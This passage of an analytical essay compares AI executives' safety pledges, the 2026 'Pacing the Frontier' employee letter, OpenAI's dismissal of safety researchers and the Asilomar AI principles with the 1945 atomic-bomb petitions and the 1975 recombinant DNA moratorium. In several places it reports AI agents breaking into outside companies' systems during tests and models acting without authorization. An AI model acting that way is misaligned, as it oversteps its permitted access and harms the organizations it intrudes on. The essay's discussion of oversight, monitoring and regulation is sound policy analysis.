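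Cambridge comes closest to meeting all three conditions. In December 1977, former members of the review board advised the new Biohazards Committee to carry out a broad review (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*). Three years later, the council revived the board to study commercial manufacturing with recombinant DNA, one of the subjects the organizers of Asilomar had set aside (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). The city's 1993 ordinance still required all users of the technology to follow both the NIH guidelines and the city's own rules.

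Even sound approval applies only from the time a public body gives it. The NIH held its public hearing on the guidelines about a year after the Asilomar scientists had ended their moratorium. If an experiment had made a technician ill during that year, she would have been exposed to a risk the public had not accepted for her, and a later vote could not have changed that. The limit is starker for Hiroshima, because Congress could not speak for the people who had died there.

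Delay also makes refusal harder. Cambridge's council intervened while Harvard was still preparing its laboratory, so it could say no without asking anyone to abandon years of work. By the time Califano put more laypeople on the NIH committee, scientists across the country had built their research around recombinant DNA, and companies were preparing to sell what it produced.

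## What AI leaders claim and what they disclaim

Companies have led the development of the most capable AI models almost from the start, whereas they came late to recombinant DNA. Their chief executives explain why people should listen to them and name decisions they should not make alone. They also promise to slow down or stop if necessary. These promises need the closest reading because whoever makes one usually keeps the power to judge when it applies.

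### Altman and the board that could fire him

Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and wrote to Elon Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world and said the project would comply with all regulation. The message became public through a lawsuit that Musk later brought against OpenAI.

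The comparison left out President Roosevelt. Einstein was also worried about a rival in 1939, but he took his worry to an elected president, who decided what to do, whereas Altman proposed to act on his own judgment and with private money. Acting on Altman's reasoning also helps to create the race he assumed. Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, while Dario Amodei left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Even if its founders are sincere, each company that sets out to be more careful than the others gives them another competitor to outrun.

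At a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, Altman said that nobody should trust any one person with this technology, himself included. He said it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. On November 17 the board fired him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and the board rehired him within the week (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

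Altman had described the company's rules correctly. The board had authority over him, but it could not enforce its decision against employees and investors who wanted him back. They may have been right, and the directors explained themselves badly. Still, the board turned out to be a check on Altman only as long as people with a financial interest in the company accepted its decisions.

Altman's recent disclaimers concern governments more than boards. In June 2026 OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On September 23 Altman told the United Nations Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and that governments accountable to their people must shape them (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation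 on AI*, 2026). He also said that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its worldview on everyone else (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026).

In the same speech, Altman kept a good deal of power for his company. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," he said, and promised that OpenAI would do so again. He argued that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether the estimate is 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. Taken literally, the first rule would stop OpenAI from training its next model, since nobody can prove that the risk is zero. The second depends on who judges the case. Altman wants common standards that would let countries compare the evidence, but until governments adopt some, OpenAI largely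 judges its own case.

Altman had said much the same earlier that month in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), adding that OpenAI would not "put the world in harm's way" to get the benefits of AI. Shontell (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*, writes that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to pause or stop development. The investors and staff were on his side in 2023, but nobody knows what they would do if he asked them to give up most of the company's value.

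### Amodei and the careful builder

Amodei's September essay begins with an argument from knowledge, much like the Franck Report's. He wrote that two developments had convinced him the industry must slow down. First, AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test that did not call for it. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

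He is well placed to know how fast AI models are improving, because he sees his company's models before the public does. His forecast about the internet deserves less weight, since it also depends on how well other people defend their computers. But unlike the Chicago scientists, he could publish his warning and let others dispute it.

In November Amodei put more weight on having built the technology well. Anthropic's founders believed that a company that developed AI carefully could draw its rivals toward better practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he finds that those companies then take an interest in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead "also accelerates the field". He still thinks Anthropic's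 record vindicates the strategy, and he told the Security Council that the company believed it had the industry's best record of preventing AI's risks.

That record is hard for outsiders to assess. To know whether Anthropic has made AI safer overall, they would have to know how fast and how carefully the other companies would have worked without it. Anthropic has also reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organizations' systems without authorization (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Even if the claim is true, it only gives people a reason to prefer Anthropic to its rivals and does not replace their consent.

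Amodei does not claim that Anthropic should decide alone. In the September essay he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slowing down would leave more time for public deliberation. This stops short of letting society decide, and he has been vague about how much control he would hand over. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes a CBS interview from the same month in which the reporter asked whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He answered that he would, "to the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. When she asked whether he meant handing over Anthropic, he retreated to "some kind of oversight, some kind of joint governance", which he expected would take years to arrange.

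His worry about a single government is reasonable, but if the right combination does not exist yet, Anthropic stays in charge until it does. In the November essay, Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely, and adds in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". At the Security Council he promised that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary". Both promises also leave the judgement to Anthropic. ABC News pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released new models shortly after their leaders called for a slower pace.

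The Scientific Panel of 1945 also disclaimed special competence while giving advice, but its members could only advise. Altman and Amodei run the companies whose conduct is in question, so even after a disclaimer they have much more power than Oppenheimer had.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Musk have taken a similar position more briefly, and both backed the direction of Amodei's September essay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on November 30 Hassabis also endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Hassabis said he looked forward to "working with governments to get this balance right", which would make him a partner in the decision. Musk received Altman's proposal in 2015, helped to found the company that came out of it, and now runs one of its competitors.

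### A law for everyone and a delay for Anthropic

Amodei's second essay, also published on November 30, asks Congress to limit his power and describes several ways he plans to use it. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, in a line that VandeHei and Allen quote. The law he outlines would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a model's training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

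Anthropic meanwhile postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage of the statement. The company had decided to require better security and better alignment, which means making a model behave in line with human intentions, before it trained those models. Amodei wrote that no incident lay behind the decision. By contrast, a pause of several weeks that Anthropic had disclosed around the start of September followed unauthorized actions by one of its models, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

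*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects. The company adopted a short version of the proposed waiting period "as an experiment". It will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it.

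Anthropic wrote the standard, found that its own work fell short and chose to delay pretraining for six weeks. In January it will decide whether it has done enough. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied. However, nobody could penalize it for starting early. When Anthropic ends the delay, it will be deciding for other people that the remaining danger is acceptable, as the biologists did when they lifted their moratorium.

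*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much time these steps would gain. The estimates are very uncertain.

| Measure | Who sets its length | Who can end it | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | Anthropic | Anthropic | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
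| 14-day wait before using each new model to improve the next | Anthropic | Anthropic | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait required by law | Congress, with an agency able to lengthen it | Congress | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months before the same two milestones |

The six-week wait causes a delay of only a few days because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run is on hold. The group suspects that its model slightly underestimates this delay. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect, despite being shorter, because it would slow every round of the process in which one AI model helps build the next. That estimate assumes that Anthropic continues the experiment throughout the period of rapid progress, which it has not promised to do.

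Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays would not be longer because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two", but by this estimate his proposed law would gain about a third of a year.

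Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", since American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that it sets Anthropic back substantially, even if the forecasters are right that it makes little difference to the danger. Investors did not seem troubled. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, and its shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the essay, though they might have risen as much or more without it.

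One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might just fit the company's normal cycle, with its computers doing other training in the meantime. Another thought an insider would expose a false announcement. Outsiders have no better way to check a company's self-imposed delay than to rely on insiders to speak up.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the offer absurdly small. After the September essay, he had compared Amodei to a man driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow to 50. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he raised the proposed speed to 85.

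### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objected to the law rather than the delay. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that testing and auditing are fixed costs, which a large lab with a single family of models can absorb but a small firm adapting a model for a few business customers cannot.

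Sacks is right that fixed costs favor large companies, and Anthropic would find it easier than most to obey rules that resemble what it already does. How much this would harm small firms depends on which models the law covered. If it covered only frontier models, most small firms would be exempt. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter.

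Other parts of the plan go against what a company trying to protect itself would ask for, which is a single national rule and protection from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. Under the plan, a company that complied with the law could still be sued for harm it had carelessly caused. Amodei also says that he publicly fought a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

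CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Sacks would instead leave safety to the developers. This seems hard to reconcile with his charge that Amodei is too self-interested to influence a law, since without one, safety would depend on the judgment of developers like Amodei.

### The White House accord

The government's main response so far has been close to what Sacks wanted. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino lists the four layers of control that companies building frontier models are supposed to establish:

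1. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use, and should keep them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors should oversee the work and receive reports from everyone involved.

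The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

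Two of the four layers have known weaknesses. The second relies on executives to listen to their staff. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. The fourth relies on directors to restrain a company's leaders, which OpenAI's directors could not do in 2023.

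Trump's signature gave public approval to the companies' earlier decision to keep building frontier models under their own supervision. Such approval can give a decision authority if the public body can refuse, hears advice from others and can reopen the question.

The government could have refused. Earlier in the year it had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and had made OpenAI release a model in restricted stages. Fortune (2026) describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency, but they show that the labs' control over their own models has limits.

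The accord does much worse on advice. Basu describes technology leaders crowded around a table with the president, and neither he nor Mascellino mentions a public hearing or any adviser from outside the industry and the administration. Cambridge's review board, by contrast, questioned both sides at length.

The accord binds nobody, so the government can reopen the question at any time. But the government would need the auditors' findings to know when to do so, and the accord sends their reports to the companies' own directors. The accord therefore adds little to the authority the companies already had. Amodei's proposed law would meet the conditions better, because it would give the government a regular power to block a model, independent tests to inform that decision, and an agency that could lengthen the waiting period as evidence came in. Congress had not passed such a law by early December,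 eleven weeks after his first essay.

### The critics and the leaders' reply

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he says. But in Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he objects that good intentions weaken under commercial pressure and that all of Amodei's proposals happen to benefit Anthropic. He is most persuasive on the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have power because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites, and who could earn far more by joining its staff, may end up like the accountants who approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

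An invited evaluator can still be useful. In November the nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's internal data and reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This was important for the public to know, but METR had no power to act on it. Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Even in the September essay, Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies. In the November essay, which Karpf had not seen, Amodei asked for all evaluators to be compulsory.

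The columnist Peggy Noonan doubts the motives of AI's builders more deeply. *History Raises Its Eyebrows at the Week in AI* (Noonan, 2026) argues that talk of benefits and risks hides the will to power, the desire for wealth and the "sheer technological sweetness" of a hard problem. Her phrase recalls Oppenheimer, who testified in 1954 that scientists who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it afterward. Mixed motives do not make a warning false, and nobody can measure them from outside, but they are a good reason not to let people certify their own fitness.

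Amodei wants the public to have a say in how people use AI. Garrison Lovely, a journalist, objects that by that point someone else has already decided to build it. Lovely argues that a democratic process would begin with whether to build a technology meant to replace human labor, and that no public would vote for it. Critics of Asilomar's agenda made much the same complaint.

Lovely published his article four days before Amodei's second essay, which partly answers it, since a government that can block training can decide whether a particular model should exist. But Amodei still regards a general halt as "infeasible and undesirable", so he would give the public a veto over particular models while treating the development of AI as already decided. Lovely's claim about how people would vote is a guess. Americans have elected a government that wants to build AI quickly, but probably few voted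 for it mainly for that reason, and people in other countries had no vote.

Aronoff (2026) argues in *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that chief executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of the regulation of their companies. This applies to both friendly and hostile coverage. Much of the argument about whether Amodei is sincere could be put aside if a law bound him whether he was sincere or not.

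The leaders have a good reply to several of these critics. Many biologists lobbied against a new federal regulator in 1977, but Altman and Amodei have asked governments for rules, which people who want to keep a decision for themselves do not normally do. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Security Council that the companies' leaders were right to say "it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster.

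The difference is real, but the American government has so far refused the request. At the same meeting, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with new global governance. An executive risks little by asking for limits that the government is unwilling to impose, and he keeps making the decisions. A better test of the leaders' sincerity will come when Congress considers a specific bill that would cost their companies money.

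It also matters what AI leaders do if no law is passed. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post used illustrative numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If things have about an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, then dropping out lowers the chance of a good outcome. That follows from the numbers, but it relies on Anthropic's own judgment that it is the safer company, and everyone bears the remaining 20% risk.

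### The statements side by side

Only the biologists of 1975 and the AI executives had much control over the work they were warning about.

| Speakers | Why others should listen | What they disclaimed | What they could still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck committee, June 1945 | They knew of a grave danger that the public could not know about. | Authority on national and international policy | Nothing about the use of the bomb |
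| Scientific Panel, June 1945 | They were among the few citizens who had been able to think about the problems. | Proprietary rights, and special competence in political, social and military problems | Nothing formally, though Stimson had appointed them to advise him |
| Szilard and his co-signers, July 1945 | They had worked on the bomb and had moral objections to its use. | The decision, which they left to Truman | Whether to go on working |
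| Asilomar scientists, February 1975 | They understood the technique and were responsible for their experiments. | Power to make permanent rules, which they left to national bodies | When to resume the work, and with what precautions |
| Altman, 2015–2026 | Someone will build AI anyway, and OpenAI will not endanger the world to do it. | Control by any one person, company or country | When OpenAI trains, releases or pauses a model, unless the government steps in |
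| Amodei, September–November 2026 | He sees the danger from inside a frontier lab, and believes Anthropic has the best safety record. | The right of any one company to manage the risks alone | When Anthropic's delay ends and what counts as safe enough, unless the government steps in |

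## How closely AI letters and meetings match 1945 and 1975

Employees of frontier labs, like their chief executives, have asked for outside help. Their July 2026 letter resembles Szilard's petition in several ways. AI experts have also met twice at Asilomar, where the biologists met in 1975, to draw up principles. How much the older cases can teach about AI depends on how close these resemblances are.

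### The employees' letter and Szilard's petition

"Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that the leading AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. It warned of a real risk that AI's capabilities would then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the models. It said that society might need to buy time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

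A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents also got into a second company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models.

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list of signers, contains 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. Willison (2026) reports that the total had risen to 1,324 by August 2. The signers ranged as widely in rank as Szilard's had, from chief scientists to recruiters and a content producer. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, which suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

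| Feature | Szilard's petition, July 1945 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | President Truman, who could forbid the attack | The US government, which was not building the models |
| Demand | No atomic attack unless Japan had refused detailed surrender terms | Tools for slowing AI development, in case the world needs them |
| Publicity | Secret until 1958 | Public from the first day |
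| Risk to signers | Surveillance, and trouble getting a security clearance | Probably low at the companies that endorsed the letter |
| Result | Truman never saw it | Endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic, but apparently no direct reply from the White House |

Szilard addressed his petition to President Truman, the one man who could stop the bombing, but the AI employees wrote to a government that did not run the labs. The signers did include several people who ran the labs, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist, and Amodei. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not sign Szilard's petition.

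The signers had reason to write to the government, since a company that slows down alone may fall behind, and rivals that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Geoff Penington, a signer from OpenAI, mentioned this difficulty. Jason Wolfe, another OpenAI signer, wrote that democratic processes should determine the pace of progress, and that they cannot work unless the public and policymakers know what is happening inside the labs. Still, the AI employees did not promise to stop anything, whereas the biologists who wrote to *Science* in 1974 stopped some of their own experiments when they asked others to stop. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, came closest to the biologists' approach when he said he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

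The demand was also much milder than Szilard's. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signers wanted the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to use it. This allowed people with very different views to sign. One OpenAI employee wrote that he was not in favor of stopping, while a colleague thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development.

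Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, thought the letter was too soft. The letter opened by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed. Soares objected that experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if they disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was weak, but thought the letter said about as much as it could without losing important signers.

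Szilard had faced the same choice. He cut his harshest passages and gained eleven signatures, but in the final petition he still told Truman what not to do and on what condition. The employees did not specify when to slow down, by how much or who should decide. Their letter is good evidence that many insiders fear what automated research may bring, but it gives officials little guidance on how to respond.

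Another letter from AI employees is closer in subject to the petition. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people urged the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of their AI. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Like Szilard's co-signers, these employees objected to a particular use of something they had helped to make. But they could appeal to companies that were able to refuse the military, though they could be penalized for it, whereas in 1945 the Army already had the bomb.

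OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", so signing it cannot have been very dangerous at either company, but almost a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names. They may have feared their managers, hostile strangers or trouble with a future employer, but the list does not show their reasons.

The letter's language has spread further than its proposal. Amodei put "pace" in the titles of both his essays. In September the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws used the same language in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), describing coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They called on the labs to coordinate themselves, whereas the employees had asked the government to help. The Trump administration opposes new global governance of AI, so the international effort the employees wanted looks unlikely for now.

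### The dismissals at OpenAI

About two months later, OpenAI dismissed three of the employees who had signed by name. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Jasmine Wang managed safety programs and, by the researchers' account, had coined the term "pacing". The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on October 1.

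OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust its work required. The company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons for the firings, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). It said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

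OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research. The company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). It also had reason to worry about security because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

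The researchers gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on October 8. They denied leaking a story about new model designs to the press, and did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also answered a more particular charge or suspicion:

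- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its rules for the investigation while he worked on it.
- **Balesni** had been working with other companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
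- **Wang** said that OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said that she had opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell which account is right. Disappearing messages would help someone hide a leak, but careful people also use them for ordinary conversations. The researchers had good reason to present their conduct favorably, and OpenAI to withhold details that might reveal its secrets or help the three in a lawsuit. There is little sign that OpenAI was punishing them for signing "Pacing the Frontier", since by the researchers' count 394 of its employees signed, including its head of safety.

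In 1945 officials also treated dissent as a security matter, both when Groves investigated Szilard and when the Army stopped his petition at Oak Ridge. Secrecy rules can have a good purpose and still give an organization a convenient way to act against its critics. In both cases the organization under criticism decided what counted as a breach.

The dismissed researchers had much more freedom to defend themselves than Szilard did. He could not publish his petition even after Hiroshima, but they published their letter about a week after the first news reports. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that on October 29 twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. A letter from members of Congress cannot compel an answer,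 but nobody in Congress could have asked Groves such questions about scientists whose work was secret.

The lawmakers also wrote that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Congress in August. It has since said that when it replayed the incident with new monitors, they flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead, which suggests that the employees' concern was justified. Their warning failed even though it reached people who could act on it, whereas the scientists of 1945 never learned how far up the chain of command theirs had gone.

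Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, the uncertainty may discourage others. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Outside evaluation would suffer most, because evaluators depend on employees willing to explain the company's data. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed independent auditors and to write clear rules for talking to them. OpenAI could accept both requests without conceding anything about the dismissals.

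### The Asilomar AI Principles

Some veterans of the 1975 conference doubted its value as a model long before AI researchers borrowed it. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who had spoken there, organized a follow-up meeting for its twenty-fifth anniversary. Blue and Hogan (2024) write in *Getting democracy wrong* that the attendees, including many of the original organizers, agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become too polarized for consensus, and commercial interests had created conflicts that weakened scientists' claim to govern themselves.

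In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce catastrophic risks, invited leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to Asilomar, along with experts in economics, law, ethics and philosophy. They met for two and a half days and reached consensus on the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which fall into three groups: research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Thousands of people and organizations later signed the principles. Leaders of AI labs also agreed to them, according to the guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

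The principles have little in common with the biologists' rules except the place where they were written. A biologist in 1975 could look up what kind of laboratory and bacteria an experiment required. The first AI principle states that researchers should aim to create beneficial rather than undirected intelligence. Blue and Hogan object that this contrast is confused, since an uncontrolled system might be beneficial and a controlled one harmful. An engineer also cannot use the principle to judge whether a planned training run is acceptable. The signers could therefore agree without giving up any work, and nobody had to check whether they kept their word.

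Blue and Hogan argue that the principles influenced public debate in three ways. They promoted longtermism, the belief that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority, which drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. They gave the public almost no part in writing the rules. They also helped the industry keep control, because wealthy people and institutions with a financial interest in AI had coordinated the process.

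The second argument is the strongest. The institute published the talks and the principles, but people outside the invited group could not influence the agenda. As in 1975, the guest list favored people who would develop the technology over others it would affect. Blue and Hogan find that both the conference and the principles left out the perspectives of groups already disadvantaged by race, gender or poverty, who suffer most from some current uses of AI. They also list prominent critics who did not attend or sign, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini.

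Blue and Hogan's argument about longtermism has held up less well. They described loss of control over AI as an abstract danger to people in the distant future, but by the summer of 2026 AI agents had broken into real companies. Blue and Hogan are also too quick to describe the meeting as looking for ways around regulation. One of the sessions they cite was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI.

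### The pause that developers did not observe

The biologists stopped first and met afterward to decide how to resume. The Future of Life Institute held its conference first and called for a pause six years later, in March 2023. Its open letter cited the Asilomar AI Principles and asked for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time. More than 30,000 people signed, but developers kept training larger models.

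The 1974 request asked biologists to give up less than the AI letter asked of companies. Berg and his co-signers put off two narrow types of experiment and could continue most of their research, whereas a pause on models beyond GPT-4 would have interrupted the main business of competing companies. The biologists also depended on public grants, and no funder with similar power backed the AI letter. The letter's failure is hard to attribute to the number of people involved, because far fewer organizations could train a model beyond GPT-4 than could splice DNA in 1974.

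Gebru, Bender and two colleagues criticized the pause letter for exaggerating what AI could do. They thought this turned attention away from the companies responsible for AI. Blue and Hogan add that the letter treated the public as passive, because it proposed giving society "a chance to adapt" to AI rather than letting society choose what to build.

The institute's next major statement partly answered this complaint. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and there was "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed it, including religious leaders and five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The biologists of 1975 set no such condition for resuming their work, though the Franck Report set a similar one for using the bomb. The short 2025 statement leaves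 open who would decide that the public had agreed, and in which countries.

### The weapons conference of April 2026

The biologists excluded weapons from their agenda in 1975, but weapons were almost the only subject when more than 100 experts met at Asilomar on April 8 and 9, 2026. The experts came from universities, research institutes, government, civil society and the AI industry, and they discussed AI's effect on nuclear and biological security. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) published the outcome in June as *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*.

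The second of the seven principles requires people to keep meaningful control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and to be able to review and override an AI system's output, even under severe time pressure. Under the fourth, frontier developers "bear a special responsibility" for anticipating nuclear and biological risks. They should assess new capabilities before releasing a model and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. This is close to Szilard's idea that the makers of a weapon have special duties, but here outsiders assigned the duty to the makers.

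The conference's secretariat adopted the principles "on the basis of deliberations" among the participants, who did not adopt them collectively. Berg and his fellow organizers had hoped to do much the same in 1975. The secretariat's text shows less about what the participants believed than one they had adopted themselves, though Berke and colleagues say openly who adopted it and describe it as a first statement, open to refinement.

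The weapons conference also needed less of a mandate than the 1975 Asilomar meeting, whose name it borrowed, even though its text used the word "must" repeatedly. Its participants were not lifting a halt on their own experiments, and governments and companies could reject their advice. In this respect it resembles the Franck Report more than the 1975 meeting.

### Whether AI is like the bomb

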